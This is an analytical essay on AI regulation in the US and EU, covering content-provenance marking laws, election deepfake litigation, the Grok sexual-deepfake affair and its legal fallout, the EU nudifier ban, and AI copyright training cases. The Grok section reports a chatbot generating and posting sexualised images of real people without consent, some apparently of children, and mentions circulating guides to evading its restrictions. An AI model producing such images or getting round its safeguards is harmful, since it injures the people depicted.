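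The similarity is partly deliberate. The chairs of the working group that wrote the EU code's marking rules said that the Californian act "played an instrumental role" in their work, according to a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026; the law actually took effect on August 2). The senator has an interest in promoting his own law, but the requirements do overlap as the chairs describe.

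The company's five million users mattered in California only until 30 September. In Europe, it would have to mark its pictures even if it had fifty users. Its size there affects only whether it may charge heavy users of its detection tool. California does not allow a company of any size to charge them.

If the consultant puts the picture on a client's campaign website in Germany, the campaign is probably a deployer and must add a label that visitors notice without clicking. California's Transparency Act requires nothing from the campaign, though a separate California law on political advertising might. If a private individual posts the picture for fun, neither Article 50 nor the Transparency Act requires a visible label.

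Next, somebody copies the picture to a social network with ten million users. From January 2027, California law requires the network to check the picture for the metadata and show users what it finds. In Europe, Article 50 does not apply to the network, and the network has too few users to fall under the Digital Services Act's extra duties for the largest platforms.

Finally, if the company never marked the picture, it could face a penalty of $5,000 per violation under the Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, which treats each day as a separate violation. If a court counted only days, a year without marks would cost $1.825 million, and the total would take more than eight years to reach $15 million. If a court counted every unmarked picture, 3,000 pictures would reach that amount. The Act's wording fits the first reading better but does not clearly exclude the second. The European maximum,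 €15 million or 3% of turnover, would be €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, though the regulator can impose much less.

| | California's Transparency Act | Article 50 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text |
| Generators covered | All that the public in California can use; before 30 September 2026, only those with over a million monthly users | All whose output people in the EU use |
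| Hidden mark | Required, with prescribed details | Required; the code of practice supplies details |
| Visible label | None since SB 1000 | Deployers label deepfakes and some text |
| Platforms | Must read, show and preserve provenance metadata from 2027 | No duty |
| Cameras | Must attach a record by default from 2028 | No duty |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel | National authorities and the AI Office |
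| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, each day separate | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Private citizens cannot sue under the Transparency Act. AB 2839, one of the election laws, let almost anyone sue, which was one reason it failed.

### The election laws and the case against them

In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", published a parody advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. In it, an AI clone of her voice called her a "diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video in July and explained only two days later that it was satire. California enacted three laws on election deepfakes that September:

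- AB 2655 required large platforms to remove some deceptive election content and label other such content during the four months before an election.
- AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing deceptive election content. According to The Washington Times (2025), its ban covered the 120 days before an election.
- AB 2355 requires a disclosure on campaign advertisements that AI has altered.

Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the bills, according to *Almost Every First Generation State AI Law Has Failed* (2026), an article republished by his lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Musk's company X Corp., the video platform Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee also sued, and the court combined all the cases as *Kohls v. Bonta*. The rulings concern only AB 2655 and AB 2839.

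Judge John Mendez ruled on AB 2655 first, holding that Section 230 preempted the whole law (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). He therefore did not need to decide whether the law would "severely chill important political speech", as the plaintiffs had argued (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*).

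When Mendez announced the ruling in court, he said it covered only X and Rumble, Courthouse News reported. The state then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider of an "interactive computer service", a term that includes practically every website with user posts. Because the ruling rests on a federal statute, Congress could allow a law like AB 2655 by amending Section 230, but the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

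AB 2839 failed on constitutional grounds, which Congress cannot change. The law applied to audio and visual media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person" to be an authentic record. It banned such media if they showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and were likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting machines that could undermine confidence in a result. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves, and anyone could publish satire, but both required a disclaimer.

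In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that AB 2839 discriminated by topic, viewpoint and speaker. It discriminated by viewpoint because it banned a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe but not one of the same candidate rescuing a child from a river, though both deceive voters. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny.

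California tried to avoid that test by comparing the law to defamation and fraud laws, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez rejected the comparison. Fraud requires that someone relied on a lie and was injured, while AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely. In a defamation case, the person whose reputation suffered sues, but AB 2839 let anyone who received the content sue even people who had only republished it. In the judge's view, this allowed almost anyone to act as a "censorship czar".

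Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He cited the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a fake Joe Biden told voters to stay at home. But the state had to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and he listed several that it had not ruled out. California could prohibit only lies about when, where and how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. It could allow only candidates who were harmed to sue. It could also fund public education or rely on fact-checking.

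The last of these suggestions is the least convincing. California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts, and to X's chatbot Grok. But X, a plaintiff in the joined cases, can weaken or abandon both at any time, and corrections are of little use if they appear after an election. Still, California had the burden of proof, and the judge found that it had not seriously explored the alternatives. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

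The ruling would leave room for a narrower law. A ban on fake recordings that give the wrong polling date would avoid most of the judge's objections. The New Hampshire robocalls, which told people not to vote at all, might fall under a law against voter interference. The Harris parody would remain legal under either law. Both decisions come from one trial judge and do not bind courts in other states. In August 2026, Kohls's lawyers were still presenting the case as a victory.

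### Is a disclosure law safer than a ban?

The Transparency Act, which requires companies to disclose where content came from, has several advantages in court over AB 2839. It requires the same hidden mark whatever the content shows, so it does not discriminate by topic or viewpoint. It does not stop anyone from publishing anything. The company states plain facts about its own product, a kind of commercial disclosure that courts have treated leniently since *Zauderer*. And because viewers do not see the mark, it cannot crowd out the message.

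But courts strike down disclosure requirements too, and *Kohls v. Bonta* is an example. AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a notice saying that somebody had manipulated it for purposes of satire or parody. California called this a simple disclosure. Mendez applied strict scrutiny and rejected it, because the notice was so large that it would often have filled the whole screen. A mandatory disclaimer, he wrote, "would kill the joke". He relied on earlier cases in which factual statements had also failed:

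- In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked a health warning that would have taken up 20% of every advertisement for sugary drinks.
- In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court ruled against a Californian law that made social media companies report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. Even a pure transparency measure faces strict scrutiny, it held, if it compels speech that is not commercial.

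Disclosure is therefore safest when it is factual, commercial and unobtrusive, and the hidden mark does well on all three counts. Its weakest point may be its effect on anonymity. The Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and a unique identifier in every picture could help somebody trace an anonymous critic through the company's records. SB 1000 reduces this risk by restricting what personal information companies may collect and keep, but it retains the identifier.

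The 2027 platform duties look more vulnerable to a lawsuit than the hidden mark. A social network could object that California is forcing it to display information beside other people's posts, and it could cite Section 230, as X did against AB 2655. California could respond with what seems a fairly strong argument, that the network only passes on information already in the file and doesn't have to remove anything or judge what is true.

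The Transparency Act is legally safer than the election deepfake bans, but it does less to stop a deception. A voter who receives a robocall in a cloned voice cannot check a file's metadata. The act would help a journalist who obtained the original recording, but only if the caller had used a generator that complied with the act.

### Minnesota's narrower ban

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake in the period before an election without the consent of the person shown and with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls also challenged this law, together with state legislator Mary Franson, but a federal judge refused to suspend it in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025). Kohls labelled his videos as parody, so the law probably did not apply to them, and Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief.

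X also sued over Minnesota's law, which punishes people who agree to spread a deepfake as well as those who spread one. The law professor Goldman (2025), in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, quotes a ruling that found no sign that X makes agreements with its users "for the purpose of disseminating deepfakes". If the law does not apply to X, X has no standing to challenge it.

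This reasoning concerns who may sue, not whether a state may ban political deepfakes. Minnesota's law may have held up better than California's partly because its wording gives fewer people grounds to challenge it. AB 2839 covered Kohls's parodies unless he added the state's disclaimer, so he could easily show that it affected him.

### Political deepfakes in Europe

The EU has no general ban on political deepfakes. Article 50 treats them like other deepfakes, and its lighter rule for satire would probably apply to the Harris parody. Because Kohls earns money from his videos, he would have to disclose that the voice was artificial, but he could do so in a way that did not spoil the joke. Even this light disclosure requirement might be unconstitutional in the United States, because it compels noncommercial speech.

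Member states can go further. Since 2018, French judges have been able to order websites to stop the spread of false information in the three months before a national election, and they must rule within 48 hours. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law on condition that judges act only when both the falsity and the risk to the vote are obvious. It weighed the restriction against its purpose and did not require the state to prove that no milder measure could work. In 2019, a Paris court refused a request about a minister's tweet. The French law resembles AB 2839 in aim, but a judge must approve each order and the test is much stricter.

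Since October 2025, an EU regulation has also required political advertisements to show who sponsored them and how much the sponsor paid. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply, so campaigns there have fewer ways to pay to promote a deepfake.

### The 2026 midterms

When the Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, three months before the midterm elections, Senator Josh Becker's office said it would help voters and journalists check where content came from. Large generators then had to mark their output, so fake campaign videos made with them should have contained a hidden mark. Voters had little chance of learning about it, because platforms do not have to show such marks until two months after the election. That requirement will not cover television advertisements in 2028, because a broadcaster is not an online platform.

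## Sexual deepfakes and the Grok affair

Courts protect some fake videos of politicians because they can be jokes or arguments, but few people defend sexual fakes of real people. For years, these came mostly from obscure "nudifier" websites, which digitally remove clothes from people in photographs. Around the turn of 2026, Grok, a mainstream chatbot, began producing sexualised images of real people in public and for free.

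### What Grok did

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available inside his social network X. In December 2025 it offered image generation and editing to all users, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or undress her. Grok itself then posted the result in the same thread.

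The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted on X comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It used an AI model to help sort a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted there in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, this gives about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine of those days.

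The group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It didn't see the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. The figure for children is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is a stronger claim than the method supports. On the other hand, neither estimate includes images that people made privately in Grok's own app.

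X first blamed its users, saying in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which, according to Virginia's lawsuit, "simply made that generation profitable". About a week later it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, but according to the lawsuit, the standalone app and website still did so. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still accessible on Grok's website, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

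### The official response

Governments reacted within days:

- **8 January:** The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.
- **10–12 January:** Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, which could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).
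- **14 January:** California's attorney general opened an investigation. Two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop.
- **23 January:** Attorneys general from 35 American states and territories wrote to xAI to demand better safeguards.
- **26 January:** The Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act.
- **3 February:** French police searched X's offices in Paris as part of a criminal investigation.
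- **17 February:** Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry under the GDPR.

The Commission's case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. Its outcome depends on whether X met the duty of the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a low risk. Vergnolle concluded from the corporate and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. X might argue that Grok is a separate service, but her conclusion seems right at least for the Grok account that posted pictures in X's own threads.

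Before the Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, it must send the company preliminary findings, let it see the file and reply in writing, and consult a board of national regulators. In its case against Meta over scam advertisements, the Commission took more than two and a half years to get from opening proceedings to preliminary findings (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the same pace, X would receive its findings in the autumn of 2028. The case against X is also politically awkward because the US Justice Department is supporting X's appeal against a separate European fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

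### The American lawsuits

No American regulator has a general power to examine a platform's risk assessments, so the affair has mostly gone to court. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that three teenagers in Tennessee sued after abusers made illegal images from ordinary photographs, including one plaintiff's school yearbook picture. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which took over xAI in February and has renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence, put the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing.

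Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection statutes, not deepfake laws. Virginia argues that the companies misled the public about their safeguards. Its complaint cites Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation.

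This choice of law probably has to do with Section 230. Its protection may not extend to images that Grok itself generated, but no state would want its whole case to depend on that unsettled point. A claim that the company lied about its own product avoids much of the problem. But the state then has to prove that the company made false or misleading statements, and showing harm to the women in the pictures is not enough.

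xAI says that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also sued users. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, it filed its first such case in July, against a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to make child abuse material. By November it had brought at least three. These suits don't settle whether xAI is also liable, because a user can be guilty of a crime and the product can still have lacked safeguards that its competitors had.

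### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main federal law on sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, predates the Grok affair. Congress passed it in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. It creates a criminal offense for individuals and requires platforms to remove offending material.

The crime is knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers authentic images and "digital forgeries", which a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from authentic ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors also have to show that:

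1. the person had not voluntarily exposed in public or commercially what the image depicts;
2. the image is not a matter of public concern;
3. the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause it. The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. The Act does not criminalize making a fake of an adult and keeping it, or selling the software used to make it. Separate federal laws already cover sexual images of children.

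The removal duty began on 19 May 2026, too late to help Grok's first victims. It applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without that person's consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty as it would a rule against unfair or deceptive practices, with civil penalties of about $53,000 per violation.

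Much of what Grok produced would not count as an "intimate" image under the Act, which covers images that show, for example, uncovered genitals, a woman's nipples or a sexual act. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini can be humiliating, but X would not have to remove it under this law.

### False notices and encrypted messages

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) oppose the removal duty, and even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of image abuse, declined to support that part of the bill. They fear that people will use it to remove lawful material, such as consensual pornography or news photographs. Platforms risk a penalty if they leave an image up, but are immune from lawsuits over removing a lawful image in good faith. Unlike American copyright law, which has a similar notice system, the Act gives the person who posted the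 image no right to object and sets no specific penalty for false requests. Trump added to the worry in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

Supporters reply that the category is narrow. A moderator can usually see whether a picture is intimate, whereas a copyright or defamation claim may need a lawyer. They add that delay does more damage here, because other users copy the image while the platform reviews it. These are good reasons to remove an image quickly, but not to deny the poster a way to contest the removal afterwards. The Digital Services Act shows that such a safeguard is possible. It requires platforms in Europe to tell users why they removed a post, offer most of them an appeal, and suspend people who often send clearly unfounded notices.

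The other objection concerns encryption. The Act exempts email but does not mention private messaging. On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company cannot look for copies of a reported image. The EFF warned that services might weaken their encryption to comply. The best reply is that a private conversation is hardly a "forum", the term the Act uses to define a platform, and that the Act requires only reasonable efforts to find copies. This reply is weaker for a company that offers both public channels and private chats, and Congress could easily have added an explicit exemption for private messaging.

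### The DEFIANCE Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not let victims sue. A federal law has allowed lawsuits over authentic intimate images since 2022, but it was not written to cover forgeries. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who knowingly share a sexual forgery, or who make one in order to share it. Victims could claim $150,000 without proving their exact losses, or $250,000 if the forgery is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

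The Senate passed the bill without objection on 13 January 2026, during the Grok affair, and it then needed approval from the House of Representatives. An earlier version passed the Senate in July 2024 but expired because the House never voted on it. The current bill will also expire if the House does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Europe bans the tool

The Commission originally proposed the AI Omnibus to postpone and simplify rules. After the Grok affair, the European Parliament asked for a ban on nudifiers as well, and legislators agreed on one in May. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that until then there had been "a big lack of legal certainty". EU law had treated sexual deepfakes mostly as a problem of content, privacy and transparency.

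The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

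- The system is intended to produce such material. This is the case of the nudifier websites.
- The system is intended for something else, but it foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This is the case that matters for Grok.

The recitals, which explain the law's reasons, suggest safeguards such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. These safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. A provider therefore doesn't break the law just because one user gets round a filter. A provider that learns of the workaround and does nothing is in a much weaker legal position, so public guides to bypassing Grok's restrictions could become evidence. According to the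 European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament had wanted from the start to exempt systems with effective safety measures.

The ban does not cover cartoons, medical imaging, pictures of invented people, or edits to an existing nude that do not make it more explicit. It also excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. The bikini pictures Grok produced therefore fall outside both the European ban and the American law, although the Digital Services Act and the GDPR may still apply to them.

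AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), a brief from a German advocacy group, supported the ban but asked for a precise definition of consent and clear rules on liability. The final text is fairly precise about consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A service built to make intimate images is also expected to collect consent reliably and be able to demonstrate it, and a box ticked by the user can hardly prove that the person in the photograph agreed.

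### Who each law reaches

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to a nudifier website and posts the result on a large public forum. The United States and the European Union both treat this as serious abuse, but they act against different people.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The man, for making the picture | Not covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not covered by the ban if he acts privately |
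| The man, for posting it | Federal crime, up to two years in prison | National criminal law; all states bound by a 2024 directive must make it a crime by June 2027 |
| The forum | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Must act promptly once notified; the largest platforms must also reduce the risk |
| The nudifier website | No federal ban on the tool | Banned; fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |

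The European ban does not cover a private individual who uses a nudifier website, because he is not a deployer. Under the American act, the crime begins when an image is published, so a website that only generates images is not covered. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudifier websites in 2024, but he had to rely on a state unfair competition law.

The European approach has an advantage for victims, because a removal request helps only after someone has found the picture, and other people may have saved it by then. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* quotes its vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". But the American law can be easier to apply in an individual case, because the victim only has to identify a picture, while a European regulator has to judge how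 an AI system behaves and whether its safeguards are good enough.

### The first days of the ban

Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. His publication, Indicator, tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. The test does not prove a breach, because the woman did not exist. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full insight into how the sites process photographs or a legal way to test them with real images donated for the purpose.

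Fines may not deter operators who hide their identity or work from outside Europe, but the companies they depend on are easier to reach. According to Mantzarlis, the sites use services from Cloudflare and Google, and the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. On the first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services. The older law may therefore turn out to be the practical way to enforce the new one.

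National authorities handle most independent nudifiers, while the AI Office handles Grok, which runs on its maker's own model and is part of a very large platform. This division was unclear to some of the authorities. Before the ban began, one national regulator said the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

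Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. She has a point about Grok, because the Digital Services Act already required X to deal with the risk, and the ban cannot punish what happened eleven months before it applied. But the ban does fill a gap for websites that undress people in photographs and send the result only to the person who uploaded them, because there is no large public platform to regulate.

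### Why agreement was easier here

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act 409 to 2 and the Senate passed it without objection, although Congress has agreed on almost nothing else about AI. One reason for this agreement is that the victim is a particular person who can say she did not consent. Another is that a law on sexual images, unlike California's ban on election deepfakes, does not favor a side in any political argument.

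The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota had already upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, largely because those laws protect privacy. That privacy reasoning applies imperfectly to deepfakes, because a fake reveals no true secret. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires harm or intent to harm and exempts matters of public concern, which addresses some of the objections that defeated California's election law.

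Commercial interests probably helped too. Virginia argues that most major AI developers had already designed their products to refuse sexualised images, so a ban requires little change from them and mainly affects competitors that had not. Large technology companies, including Meta, supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but they have much more to lose from rules on the books, articles and photographs they use for training.

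## Training on copyrighted works: fair use against opt-out

To train a language model, a company copies an enormous number of texts, many of them under copyright. In the United States, a judge later weighs four factors to decide whether the copying was fair use. In the European Union, a statute permits the copying in advance if certain conditions are met, including that the copyright holder has not opted out. The decisions so far only partly support the conclusion, often drawn by commentators, that the United States is permissive and Europe strict.

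### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Nobody owns the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a rival search engine. Thomson Reuters refused to license the headnotes to a competitor, so Ross bought training material from another company that had used the headnotes, according to the ABA Journal.

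That company, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question, often based on a headnote, and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Ross's software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stresses in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the software was not generative AI, because it only returned existing passages from opinions.

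In February 2025 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a Delaware trial court, ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it. He left more than 19,000 other headnotes for trial. The ruling was the first American decision on fair use and AI training data, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Ross won on the second factor, because headnotes are not very creative, and on the third, because its users never saw them. It lost on the first and fourth, which Bibas gave more weight. Ross had copied the headnotes to compete with their owner, and the copying threatened both the market for legal research and a possible market for training data.

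The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit heard the case on 11 June 2026 and upheld the ruling on 29 September. Ross argued that training was a different use from publishing headnotes. The court considered it only an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. In April the same court had found that a website probably made fair use of technical standards when it republished them word for word. Those standards had become part of building codes, and the website aimed to tell people what the law is, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. This court therefore gives more weight to why a company copies and whom the copying hurts than to whether customers see the copy.

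Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong, under which copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. The objection is reasonable for headnotes, since editors generally follow the court's own language, but it doesn't help companies that train on novels.

Rightholders read the decision much more broadly, as in Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The judges said explicitly that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision binds trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, while most of the large AI cases are in California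 and New York. A chatbot trained on Westlaw's headnotes and sold to law firms would be much closer to Ross's search engine than a general chatbot that drafts emails is.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections such as Library Genesis. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Three authors sued the company, which had kept the digital copies in a permanent library and trained models on selections from it.

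In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on each use separately:

- **Training was fair.** He called it "spectacularly" transformative, because the model learns from books in order to write something different. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books.
- **Scanning the purchased books was fair.** Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and had destroyed, and Anthropic did not pass the scans on.
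- **Building the pirate library was not fair.** Anthropic had kept books it no longer meant to train on, and every download replaced a copy it could have bought.

The authors also complained that Claude would help people flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. In his view, copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition.

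### The $1.5 billion settlement

Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) described the ruling as nuanced, but the part that went against Anthropic exposed it to large damages. American law lets a copyright holder claim *statutory damages* without proving any loss, if the work was registered in time. These normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In July 2025 Alsup let the case go ahead on behalf of everyone with an eligible book in two of the pirate collections. Anthropic agreed in September to settle for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in American history according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh 'Fair Use'*.

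The list of eligible books had about 482,460 titles, far fewer than seven million, because the collections contained many duplicates and many books had no timely U.S. copyright registration.

| | Per work | For 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Normal statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,110 | $1.5 billion |
| Normal maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

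Anthropic therefore paid about four times the normal minimum and 2% of the maximum a jury could have awarded. Lawyers' fees come out of the sum per title, and authors often share it with their publishers. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year AI training licence at $5,000 a title, half of which would go to the author. On these figures piracy cost Anthropic less per title than a licence would have, although the settlement, unlike a licence, does not permit future training.

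The settlement covers only past conduct and leaves open claims about Claude's output. It also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled in a case brought by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, who had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had discussed licences with publishers but gave up and downloaded the books from pirate libraries.

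Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) summarises. He rejected both of their main arguments. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to make it do so got no more than 50 words out of it. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. He called this circular, because they are owed a fee only if the use is not fair.

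Chhabria thought a third argument, *market dilution*, could have won. A model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of new novels, which take sales from human-written ones even if they copy nothing. But the authors barely raised the point and had no evidence for it, so Meta won. Chhabria wrote that in many circumstances such training would be illegal without permission. Contreras (2026), in a table of decisions, summarizes the holding as "usually not fair use", with an exception for Meta because of "poor lawyering".

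The first and fourth factors carried most of the weight in all three cases. This is how the courts assigned each factor:

| Factor | Ross (trial court) | Bartz, training | Bartz, pirate library | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose of the use | Rightholder | Developer | Rightholder | Developer |
| 2. Nature of the work | Developer | Rightholder | Rightholder | Rightholder |
| 3. Amount taken | Developer | Developer | Rightholder | Developer |
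| 4. Market effect | Rightholder | Developer | Rightholder | Developer, for lack of evidence |

### Three disagreements about fair use

**Pirated copies.** Alsup treated Anthropic's pirate library as a separate use and rejected the fair use defence for it. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose. The facts differed somewhat, since Anthropic wanted a permanent library for many uses. But a developer who downloads a pirated novel, trains on it and deletes it cannot know which approach a court will take. Alsup doubted that even a copy used and deleted in this way would be lawful. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightholders, argues that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Lee (2025), a law professor who later filed a brief on OpenAI's side, told a Senate committee that Alsup's remarks on pirated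 books went further than his case required.

Meta still faces the authors' claim that it uploaded parts of the books to other people while downloading them, as file-sharing software usually does. The fair-use ruling on training does not cover this claim, because it is hard to see how sharing the books with others helps to train a model.

The US Copyright Office supported the dilution theory in a May 2025 report, while conceding that it was "uncharted territory". The US Department of Justice opposes the theory in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the New York litigation against OpenAI. The statement calls Chhabria's reasoning on the fourth factor "deeply flawed", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest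 in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), the department argues that output is a separate use from training, so a court should not count it when judging the training, and that a new book in the same genre harms an old one only through ordinary competition, unless it is substantially similar. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* goes further and calls the dilution theory unconstitutional.

The second point is stronger, because copyright has never protected romance novelists from competition with one another, and it would be odd if the tool they used changed that. Chhabria answers that no pupil taught to write can produce a thousand novels in an afternoon, and that the statute requires courts to consider the effect on the market without saying that the effect must come from copies.

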